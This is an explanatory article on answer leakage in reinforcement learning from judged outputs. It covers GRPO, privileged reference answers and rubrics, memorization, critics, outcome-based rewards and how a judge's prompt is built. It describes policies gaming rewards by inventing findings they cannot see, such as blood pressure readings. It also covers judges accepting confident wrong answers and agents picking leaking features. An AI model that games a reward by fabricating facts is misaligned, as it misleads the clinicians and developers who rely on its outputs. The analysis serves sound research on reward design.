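# Leakage of answer information into reward models in reinforcement learning from judged outputs

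## How training on judged outputs works, and who sees what

Reinforcement learning from judged outputs trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method for work that no simple program can grade, such as medical notes, reviews of scientific papers and contract drafts. The judge is usually a second language model, and developers often give it material that the model being trained never receives, such as a specialist's answer or the record of what later happened to a patient.

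Giving a reward model information about the answer can make its scores more accurate. It can also raise the scores of answers that the model being trained had no way to work out, so training rewards lucky guesses and invented details. This second effect is called answer leakage.

### One pass through the loop

In one example, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write clinic notes (*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*). Software transcribes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and the model turns the transcript into a structured note for the medical record.

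1. The algorithm picks a transcript and gives it to the policy, the standard name for the model under training.
2. The policy writes three notes for that one transcript. Sampling involves chance, so the notes differ.
3. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, splits each note into single factual claims. It checks what share of those claims the conversation supports, and what share of the conversation's own claims the note covers. The two shares combine into one reward between 0 and 10.
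4. The algorithm compares each note's reward with the average of the three, and shifts the policy's weights so that above-average notes become likelier and below-average notes less likely.
5. The algorithm moves on to the next transcript, and goes through the whole set up to three times.

The combined score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on conversations from a second dataset not used in training. GPT-5, used as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but had almost no preference on factuality. Gains measured by the training judge may therefore not fully carry over to a different judge.

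Step 4 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. Older methods train an extra network, the critic, to predict how much reward an output will earn, and then ask whether the output did better or worse than predicted. The critic is typically as large as the policy itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, so it is expensive. GRPO drops it and uses the group's average as the yardstick. If three notes earn 8, 7 and 6, the average is 7 and their advantages are +1, 0 and −1:

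$$A_j = r_j - \bar{r}$$

Many versions also divide by the spread of the group's rewards and add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Because of the subtraction, adding two points to all three notes' scores would not change training. Information available to the judge, including leaked answer information, therefore affects training only when it changes the scores of some outputs relative to others for the same prompt.

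The judge in this loop is a language model that is given instructions but not trained specifically for judging. A reward model also judges outputs, but it is first trained on labels or on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A developer can read a judge's prompt to see what information it was given, whereas the information a reward model learned during training is harder to inspect.

Either can also use a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is a model solution, often written by a person who had more information than the policy has. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is the sum of the weights of the good features present and the bad features absent, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a clinic note might give 3 for recording an allergy,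 1 for stating the follow-up date, and −2 for inventing an examination finding. A note that records the allergy, omits the date and invents nothing earns (3 + 2) / 6, or 0.83. Rubrics seem to be worth the effort of writing them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their best rubric reward beat a judge's single overall rating by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. But somebody has to write the criteria, and a criterion such as "mentions the fracture" may be based on a scan that the policy never gets.

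### Who sees what

The deployment input, *x*, is everything the policy will receive in real use, and *y* is the output. Privileged information, *z*, is anything outside *x* that is available to the judge, the reward model or a teacher during training. The table shows which information each participant usually has.

| Participant | Has the deployment input *x*? | May also have | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
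| Policy | Yes | Its own output so far | Training |
| Judge or reward model | Usually | Reference answer, rubric, later records, final decisions | Training |
| Human labeller | Usually | Memory of the visit, the complete file, knowledge of the outcome | Mostly before training |
| Critic (absent in GRPO) | Yes | Reference answer, rubric, hidden state of a simulation | Training |
| Evaluator | Yes | Reference answers and outcomes, sometimes the same rubric as the judge | During and after training |
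| Deployed system | Yes | Its own output so far | Real use |

The first and last rows match because training is meant to produce a policy that is deployed on its own, without any of the better-informed participants.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, gives the policy, the patient simulator and the judge different information. The policy plays a doctor who interviews a simulated patient by text, and it sees only the conversation and, where one exists, a basic chart. The simulator has the full case file but not the rubric, the doctor's reasoning or the diagnosis the doctor submits, so it cannot accidentally confirm the doctor's guess. The judge receives the true scenario in every call. The evaluation is less separate from training because the researchers scored the policy on new cases from the same generator, using the rubric pipeline that had supplied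 the reward. They therefore treat results on outside benchmarks as their main evidence.

Labellers are easy to overlook because their extra knowledge enters before training starts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, recommends checking whether experts independently reach the same answer when they have only the instructions and information that the model has. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous to train on.

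A critic estimates the reward but does not set it. *Le Critique* (2026) proposes giving the critic oracle answers, rubrics or hidden states to improve its predictions and make the updates less noisy, without changing the training objective. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a critic with the reference answer sped up learning on mathematics problems, but scores on a separate competition test, AIME 2025, peaked earlier and then fell. The paper attributes this to overfitting on a small dataset.

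### Leakage in ordinary machine learning

The term leakage comes from predictive modelling. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that the modeller could not legitimately use. The paper recommends separating learning from predicting and checking that each input would legitimately be available when the prediction is made. The discussion under *three subtle examples of data leakage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a shorter definition that also covers evaluation: using information in training or evaluation that would not be available in deployment.

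Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort the errors into eight types under three headings.

- The training and test data do not stay apart. Researchers may have no test set at all, process both sets together, choose features using both, or leave duplicates across the two.
- The model uses an illegitimate feature. Their example is a model that predicts high blood pressure from, among other things, whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure.
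- The test set does not represent the cases of interest. It may predate the training data, share patients with it, or leave out the hard cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan found such errors affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The second heading is the closest to answer leakage. It is also the only one they don't subdivide, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular problem.

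Where records carry dates, a rule can settle part of that judgement. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows a feature only if it dates from no later than the time of prediction. A model that predicts on admission whether a patient will die in hospital may therefore use the diagnoses present on arrival but not the length of the stay. Bao and colleagues then had AI agents build such models and choose the features themselves. Agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6-astra each chose a leaking feature in all 10 runs when pursuing a high validation score, and in none of 10 when the instructions limited them to information known at admission. A month earlier, an older DeepSeek model had still leaked in 9 of 10 runs despite that instruction. A simple selection procedure with no language model made the same choices as the unconstrained agents, so optimization can select a leaking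 feature without any intent to leak.

### Answer leakage and answer keys

In these older cases, the model's inputs include the forbidden information. Accuracy drops when that information is missing at deployment, so people have a chance to notice the error. With a judged output, the score can reflect the forbidden information even when the policy's input contains none of it.

Answer leakage occurs when privileged information reaches the reward and raises the score for something other than the ability wanted at deployment. In the clinic note example, suppose the developers replace the check against the conversation with a comparison against the note that the doctor filed. The doctor measured a blood pressure of 150 over 95 and typed it in without saying it aloud. The judge now marks notes down for omitting a raised blood pressure. Two of the policy's three notes correctly omit it, since the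 transcript contains no reading. The third contains an invented reading that happens to be high, and it gets the best score. GRPO then makes similar notes more likely. Formally, the policy learns from the score averaged over the possible values of *z* given *x*.

The reward that Jhaveri and colleagues used avoids this problem because it is source-grounded: it credits a statement only if the conversation supports it.

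An answer key is privileged information that only checks an output whose correct content the policy can work out, or fairly predict, from *x*. The solution to an algebra problem is a simple example, and a simulated patient's case file in *ResidencyRL* is a better one. In one case, a woman reports swollen lips, and her file shows that she recently started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling. The simulator must withhold the drug's name unless the policy, acting as the doctor, asks for it. The judge knows the name from the start, but the reward is still sound because the policy can learn it by asking, which is the skill the developers want. In the published example, the policy asked and made the right diagnosis.

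Whether a judge's reference works as an answer key or a leak depends on what information the model is given. A worked example in OpenAI's guide shows this, apparently by accident. It trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. The judge's prompt contains the company's entire security policy and a reference explanation, but the sample training rows give the model only the question. No expert could answer from the question alone, so the example fails OpenAI's own check. The right answer is "yes" in four of the six sample rows and "no" in none, so a model could earn a good part of the reward by always answering "yes". The rows are only illustrations, and adding the security policy to the model's prompt would fix the problem. The same judge could then use the same reference as an answer key.

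Harder cases arise when the reward is outcome-grounded, meaning that it is based on comparing an output with what happened later. *MedUPS* (Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues, 2026) cuts published case reports into 21,874 decision points. The policy gets the case so far and a question about the next step, and writes eight answers. The judge compares each answer with what the report describes next. Some of these continuations are predictable from the case so far, such as urgent dialysis when a patient's potassium stays dangerously high despite treatment. Others must depend on a doctor's habits or on what the hospital had available.

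Ben Shoham and colleagues award only 4 of 14 points for whether the visible case supports the answer. An unsupported guess that fully matches the report can still earn the other 10. A careful answer that the report does not confirm keeps its 4 points for support but loses the 6 for correctness. This reward probably works as an answer key on some prompts and a leak on others, and an average score does not show how many prompts fall into each group.

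### Other things that go by the name of leakage

Much of the literature uses "data leakage" to mean that test questions appear in a model's training data, which is also called contamination. Contamination inflates test results through memorization and can happen without a judge. In privacy research, "leakage" means that a model discloses personal or confidential data to someone who should not have it. A judge can leak answers into a reward without disclosing any private data, though a medical record in a judge's prompt raises both concerns.

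Preference leakage is the most likely to cause confusion, since it also involves judges. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the term for a judge's bias towards a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Two models are related if one is derived from the other or both belong to the same family. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained student models on each set of answers, and had the three original models judge the students in pairs. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If one judge gives its own student 60% and the other gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%.

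The measure averaged 24% with one base model and 28% with another for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is common but not universal. Here the student picks up the judge's preferences in style, format and wording. This can happen when the judge sees only the question and the answers, so hiding the reference answer from it would not help.

### Four routes into training

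The most direct way for answer information to reach the judge is through its prompt. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a system in which a developer writes a template and the software fills it with the model's output and any field from the training row, including a reference answer. Developers therefore have to decide, field by field, what the judge may read.

Answer information can also leak through the reward model's training inputs. If the examples contain traces of the label, such as a phrase found only in accepted papers' files, the reward model can learn to reward those traces instead of quality. It will then keep rewarding them when the original labels are no longer available.

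The judge's feedback can also carry answer information to the policy when it includes more than a score, such as a written critique, a hint, or word-by-word guidance from a teacher that has the answer. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured this leakage crudely by searching training outputs for words such as "hint" and "secret". The share of outputs containing these words rose during training for every kind of hint, and a penalty reduced it only slightly. The increase did not appear in tests of the student model, which works without hints. This is somewhat reassuring, but a keyword search cannot detect when a model uses a hint without mentioning it.

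Evaluation is the fourth route, and information can leak in either direction. An evaluator that shares the judge's privileged information will tend to favor whatever the judge rewarded. Test answers can also leak into the judge. *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge for agents that operate computers, guards against this at three points: the examples that train the judge, the search for a good judging prompt, and the fitting of its scores. For the prompt search, the developers tuned the success criteria on about 20 human-annotated task recordings and did not use the benchmark's true answers.

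## What a reward teaches when it depends on facts the model cannot see

When a doctor types in a blood pressure reading without saying it aloud, a policy that sees only the transcript writes the same kinds of note whether the reading was 150 or 120. If the reward still depends on the reading, training moves the policy towards the notes that score best on average across visits whose transcripts look alike.

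### Averaging over the hidden facts

Write *R*(*x*, *y*, *z*) for the reward and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the policy writes *y* when given *x*. Training tries to maximize the expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big]$$

The policy samples *y* from *x* alone, so for a given *x* the output and the hidden fact are independent. The order of the two inner averages can therefore change:

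$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\bar R(x,y)\big],\qquad \bar R(x,y)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,R(x,y,z)$$

For each *x*, the best policy writes the output with the highest average reward over the possible values of the hidden fact *z*, weighted by their probabilities. If *x* determines *z*, the average has only one term and the best output is the correct one, as in the answer key case. If several values of *z* remain possible, the best output also depends on the sizes of the rewards and penalties, so it may not be the one that is correct for the most likely value.

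A policy does not need good reasoning to maximize a reward that depends only on the final answer. *BOW* (2025) proves that some optimal policies for such a reward write arbitrary reasoning, then give the best possible prediction from the context and that reasoning.

### When an invented finding pays

Suppose that a finding is absent from the transcript but appears in a share *p* of the doctors' notes for visits like this one. A policy that asserts it earns 1 if the doctor's note contains it and loses *c* if not. Leaving it out earns 0. The average reward for asserting it is

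$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,c,$$

which is positive when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). The table shows what happens when 80% of the doctors' notes contain the finding. The last column gives the score under a source-grounded reward, which charges *c* for any statement that the transcript does not support.

| Penalty *c* | Guessing pays when *p* exceeds | Average reward for guessing at *p* = 0.8 | Same guess, source-grounded reward |
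|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −9 |

Guessing raises the expected reward until the penalty *c* reaches four times the reward for a match. Many judges also mark a note down for omitting something in the reference, which strengthens the incentive to guess. If the penalty for an omission is *m*, the threshold for *p* drops to *c*/(1 + *c* + *m*), so with *m* = 1 the same guess raises the expected reward until *c* reaches 8. Under the source-grounded reward, the guess never raises the expected reward, because the score does not depend on *p*.

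*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. It considers graders that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", and proves that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined grade this way. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. Solving *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*) for *t* gives back the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*).

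Answer leakage differs importantly from their setting, where a model that doesn't know a birthday could in principle have learned it. No amount of training can supply a blood pressure reading that is missing from the transcript. A penalty also still allows some guessing, since it only sets how sure the policy must be before it guesses. With *c* at 9, the policy still gains by inventing a finding that 95% of doctors would have recorded. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but a reader of a medical record takes the entry to mean that somebody took the measurement.

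Where abstaining is an acceptable answer, rewarding it changes behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward was 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty and 0 for an error. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By the averaging argument, abstaining on everything would have maximized that reward, so something else in the training, probably a penalty for moving away from the original model, must have kept it answering.

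### A lucky guess inside a GRPO group

GRPO compares each output's reward with the group's average, so the effect of extra credit depends on which outputs get it. For example, a judge that ignores the hidden reading gives four notes for one transcript scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. In the second row of the table, the judge adds 0.3 to every note's score. In the third, it adds 0.3 only to the first note's score, because that note contains an invented reading that happens to match the doctor's.

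| | Scores | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reading ignored | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
| 0.3 added to all | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
| 0.3 added to the first | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.475 | +0.025, −0.075, −0.075, +0.125 |

The first note, which is the worst, now gets a small push upwards, with its advantage going from −1.41 to +0.30. The two middle notes go from 0 to −0.90, so they are pushed down for leaving out something the model could not have known. Dividing by the spread of the scores magnifies these changes.

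That division also undermines penalties. Suppose the notes in a group are equally good except that some assert the hidden finding and the others omit it. The group then contains only two scores, and the division makes the gap between them the same size whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If the finding matches on 80% of visits, training reinforces guessing on those visits and discourages it equally on the rest. The policy therefore learns to guess whenever *p* exceeds one half, however large *c* is. Other differences between the notes weaken this effect, and Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses as a baseline, avoids it by subtracting the average without dividing.

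Within a group, nothing distinguishes luck from skill. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, make this their starting point: two outputs with the same result get the same update, even if one was a confident success and the other a lucky guess. They split the uncertainty about whether an output will succeed into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x,y,z)\mid x,y\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid x,y,z]\mid x,y\big)$$

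Here *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first term is the noise that remains even when *z* is known. The second, which they call the privileged-information gap, is the part that knowing *z* would remove. For a finding that matches on 80% of visits, the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and all of it belongs to the gap because the doctor's note shows whether the finding matches.

One method asks the policy, before scoring, whether its output will succeed, and then gives extra weight to outputs for which the prediction was wrong. Late in ordinary training on science questions, 34% of the outputs that the model expected to succeed failed. Doubling the weight of the mispredicted outputs reduced this to 24%, while reweighting outputs at random left it at 33%. Average accuracy rose by only one point, less than with random reweighting, so the benefit lies in the model's estimates of its own success.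 The method could backfire with a leaking reward, because if the policy expects an invented reading to fail and it happens to match the answer, the lucky guess gets double weight.

### Memorizing when prompts repeat

The averaging argument assumes that training covers many visits that look alike to the policy but have different hidden facts. A small training set breaks that assumption. If one transcript comes up fifty times, always with the same doctor's note behind it, *z* takes only one value for that *x*. The policy can then recognize the case from the transcript's wording and learn the hidden reading by trial and error, which raises training reward without teaching it anything useful.

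Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, created a nearly pure case of a reward that depends on facts the model cannot see. In 814 training runs, they taught two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". One of their graders marked 35% of wrong answers as correct, using an arbitrary scrambling function of the question and answer, so the models could not predict which ones. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers on training questions but 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

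Repeating questions caused most of the increase in wrong answers that the judge accepted. Yue and Vance used a lenient judge and varied how often each question came up within the same 120 steps. After a single repeat, the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points. By the fifth time a question came up, the rise was 24 to 28 points. Training for a hundred more steps with the same number of repeats added 3 points for one model and none for the other.

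How much a model memorizes also depends on what it learned earlier. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems, each repeated eight times to fill every batch of 64. A small Llama model reached 99% of its highest training reward by step 55 and gained 10.8 points on a separate mathematics test. A Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 steps to reach the same share of its own highest reward, and gained 29.7 points. A fast rise in reward can therefore be a sign of memorization.

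These problems had answers that a model could work out. A wrong label is closer to a hidden fact, because the model can't reach it by reasoning from the problem. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted up to 90% of the labels, the Llama model's training reward rose almost as it had with clean labels, but its test results worsened once half or more were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable harm with only 20–30% of labels wrong, and more harm as that share grew. The two results differ on how much noise is safe, but neither gives any reason to trust a rising training reward.

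A model can also memorize false statements that the grader never checked. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) rewarded six models for correct final answers and extracted false claims from the reasoning that led to them. They then turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question and tested later versions of the model. The models' tendency to pick the false claim rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false claims from questions outside the training set. It rose almost as much when the model had retracted the claim soon after making it. The increase occurred in a single pass through the training questions, so some memorization happens without repeated passes. Similarly, if a model writing a clinic note invented a finding that happened to match one it could not see, the reward would also reinforce every other invention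 in the note.

### What reaches new questions

Even if learning specific hidden answers doesn't help a model beyond the training questions they belong to, a judge that knows the answers might still teach the model which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance tested this with an answer key, a much stronger model as judge, and a judge that could read the reference answer. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

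They compared each trained model with a simple rule for the untrained one, which samples 32 answers to each question and abstains where the samples agree least, as often as the trained model abstains. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Training with the stronger judge scored 0.3 points above it and training with the judge given the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. The graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Training did let the models do in one attempt what had previously taken 32.

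A new question arrives without its grader, so the policy can use only what it sees in the question and its own confidence. General patterns do carry over. For several kinds of grading error, Yue and Vance divided the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| What the grader got wrong | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers by the arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
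| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

In one case, the training set had twelve questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions about former-state capitals it had known, and it said "I don't know" to 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave 94% of the refused capitals correctly. They then held everything else fixed and set the twelve verdicts by hand, using a grader as lenient overall as the answer key. The refusal rate was 5% when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

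For answer leakage, this suggests that a policy may well learn the habit of supplying the doctor's readings, though it won't learn to know what they are. For example, the policy can see when a transcript mentions headaches, and if training rewards it for then writing down a raised blood pressure, it will probably do the same on new visits. The experiments covered only short answers, so applying their results to long clinical notes is an extrapolation.

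### Why a critic may see the answer

A critic can receive *z* without causing this problem, because its estimate only serves as a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Let *h* be the prompt plus everything written so far, *a* the next token (a word or piece of a word), and *b*(*h*, *z*) the critic's estimate. The baseline's average contribution to the policy's gradient, the direction of the update, is

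$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\,\big|\,h\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[b(h,z)\mid h\big]\;\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)=0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A better-informed critic makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

The first step in that equation requires *z* to be independent of the token the policy is choosing, given *h*. *Le Critique* explains that a reference answer written in advance meets this condition. The rest of the policy's output, the reward it earned and any feedback on it fail the condition because they can all depend on the chosen token. The paper compared critics with and without privileged information in four experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the privileged critic gave the highest training reward in each. It helped most in Sudoku, where the critic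 received the solved grid and no longer had to work out whether a half-filled one could be completed. A teacher that sees the answer and guides the policy word by word has no such guarantee, because the policy learns to imitate the teacher.

The guarantee applies to whatever reward the developers chose. If invented readings increase that reward, a critic given the doctor's note will help the policy learn to invent them sooner.

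It also concerns the average direction of the updates, not how well the policy does on new problems. This helps explain why test scores peaked earlier with the privileged critic in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. The experiment used 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve, and 1,500 rounds of 1,024 outputs each, or more than a thousand attempts per problem. With so much repetition, less noisy updates may simply make the policy overfit sooner.

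The experiment may not meet the conditions for the guarantee either. It appears to have kept λ = 0.99, which mixes the critic's later predictions into the credit for each token. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic can bias the updates. *Le Critique* used λ = 1 throughout.

### The case for rewards from the future

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward should still use later events. They argue that a judge that rereads the policy's own input can pass on its own biases and limitations, whereas an outcome nobody knew at prediction time adds new evidence. Their method depends on rewarding the policy using outcomes it could not see when it made its prediction.

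Qwen3-32B was trained to forecast yes-or-no events from news published before a cutoff date. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. A separate, fixed model reads later news and decides whether the event occurred, without seeing the forecast. Every training event was settled after the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not recall the result. The reward is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

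The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average reward is

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

If the answer is correct with probability *p* and the model forecasts *q*, the average log score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its derivative with respect to *q*, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero when *q* = *p*. At *p* = 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.50 on average, and a forecast of 0.99 scores −0.93. The policy still learns the guess with the highest average reward, which is now an honest statement of uncertainty.

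This works only on average, over many events. When an event happens, GRPO reinforces the most confident "yes" in the group, even if a cautious forecast was wiser. A confident forecast loses much more when it is wrong, but this restores the balance only if the update preserves the relative sizes of the rewards. Turtel and colleagues subtract the group's average reward and do not divide by the spread. They had 5,120 training examples in batches of 32, so one full pass took 160 batches, and their results label the trained model with the number 160. If that number counts training steps, the policy saw each event once and had little chance to memorize outcomes.

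They tested the model on 500 later events from the same generator and on 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting site. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from how often events happen. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated events | Calibration error, generated events |
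|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size, and the Metaculus result shows that the gain was not confined to the researchers' own questions. But the untrained model had hardly any skill, since answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the improvement could come from learning how often such questions resolve to "yes". The baselines do not include a forecaster that always predicts that rate, which would have shown how much.

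Turtel and colleagues expect the approach to extend to free-text outcomes, but they tested only yes-or-no events. A clinic note fits the scheme less easily because it either states a reading or leaves it out, with no place for an 80% probability. Scoring the note on whether it matches the doctor's record leads again to the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*).

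## Reference answers and rubrics in the judge's prompt

Judges tend to reward answers that merely sound right when they have too little information, but giving them too much may lead them to reward facts that the policy had no way of knowing.

### The fields of a judge's prompt

The table shows six common fields of a judge's prompt, using the clinic note as the example.

| Field | What the judge can check with it | What it can reveal |
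|---|---|---|
| Question or task | Whether the note does the job asked for | Nothing, if the policy has the same text |
| Source (the transcript) | Whether the conversation supports each statement | Nothing, unless the judge's copy is fuller than the policy's |
| Reference answer (the doctor's note) | Whether the content matches | Everything the doctor knew and did not say aloud |
| Rubric | Separate requirements, one at a time | Facts from the doctor's note, reworded as requirements |
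| Annotations (people's comments on earlier notes) | What experienced readers count as an error | The annotators' extra knowledge, or the verdict on the very note being scored |
| Output (the policy's note) | The content and wording of the note | A proposed answer, which the judge may simply adopt |

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge prompt with nearly all of these fields. The judge scores agents that write emails and messages for a user and might disclose something private. Its prompt contains the user's instruction, the results of the agent's earlier searches, and the agent's stored memories, all of which the agent also has. The prompt then adds privileged information: two responses that other models wrote for the same task, and several people's comments on them. The new response comes last.

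### The case for telling the judge more

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue that a grader should have information that the graded model lacks, because comparing an answer with a solution is easier than solving the problem. Their examples include worked solutions, question-specific guidelines, earlier ratings and image descriptions. On RewardBench, which tests whether graders choose the response people prefer, such information raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. It raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as Pro's without the information.

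On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, both graders came to agree with the average human rating more closely than a single human rater did. Reference answers helped most, adding more than 0.20 to the correlation. The extra information also made the grader less likely to favour an answer for its formatting, but did not reduce its tendency to prefer its own answers.

Some of the Vibe-Eval gain may come from a different kind of leakage, because the paper describes having a model write guidelines for each question from all the human ratings of that question, and then measures agreement with human ratings. The reference answers came with the benchmark, so this problem doesn't affect the gain from them. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues graded finished answers and did not train any model on the scores, so a hidden fact in a reference could lead the judge to misrank two answers but could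 not teach a model to guess.

The danger of omitting the reference is clearest when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference. Zhou then trained the model to favor accepted answers over rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before.

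Using a better judge, or more judges of the same kind, did not solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. When three models from different families had to agree, they still accepted 55%, and training against all three produced wrong answers that a fourth model accepted more often than before.

The 20% figure comes from a deliberately difficult setting, in which the model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, TPR the share of correct answers the judge accepts and FPR the share of wrong ones it accepts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

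$$\text{gap}=(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\;\le\;1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.735. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 0.086. A judge without a reference is therefore most dangerous on problems the policy usually gets wrong, where it also has the most left to learn.

### Making the judge answer first

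The judge in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems itself, but seeing a finished answer led it to accept wrong ones. When told to recompute the solution and reject when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

Blind solving also hides the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem. It gave almost the same result and accepted 97% of correct answers. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it solves a share *s* of the problems, its false acceptance rate is at most 1 − *s*, or 7% here. The rate under the recompute instruction was ten times this limit, so the judge had evidently taken its solution from the policy's answer, which it could see.

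Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy barely changed, but even rewarding exact matches with the true answers raised it by only about 3 percentage points in this set-up.

In blind solving, the judge works from the deployment input *x* alone, so it has no hidden fact to pass on. If it repeatedly fails to reach the reference answer, *x* may lack necessary information, and a developer could treat the failures as a warning about the training example.

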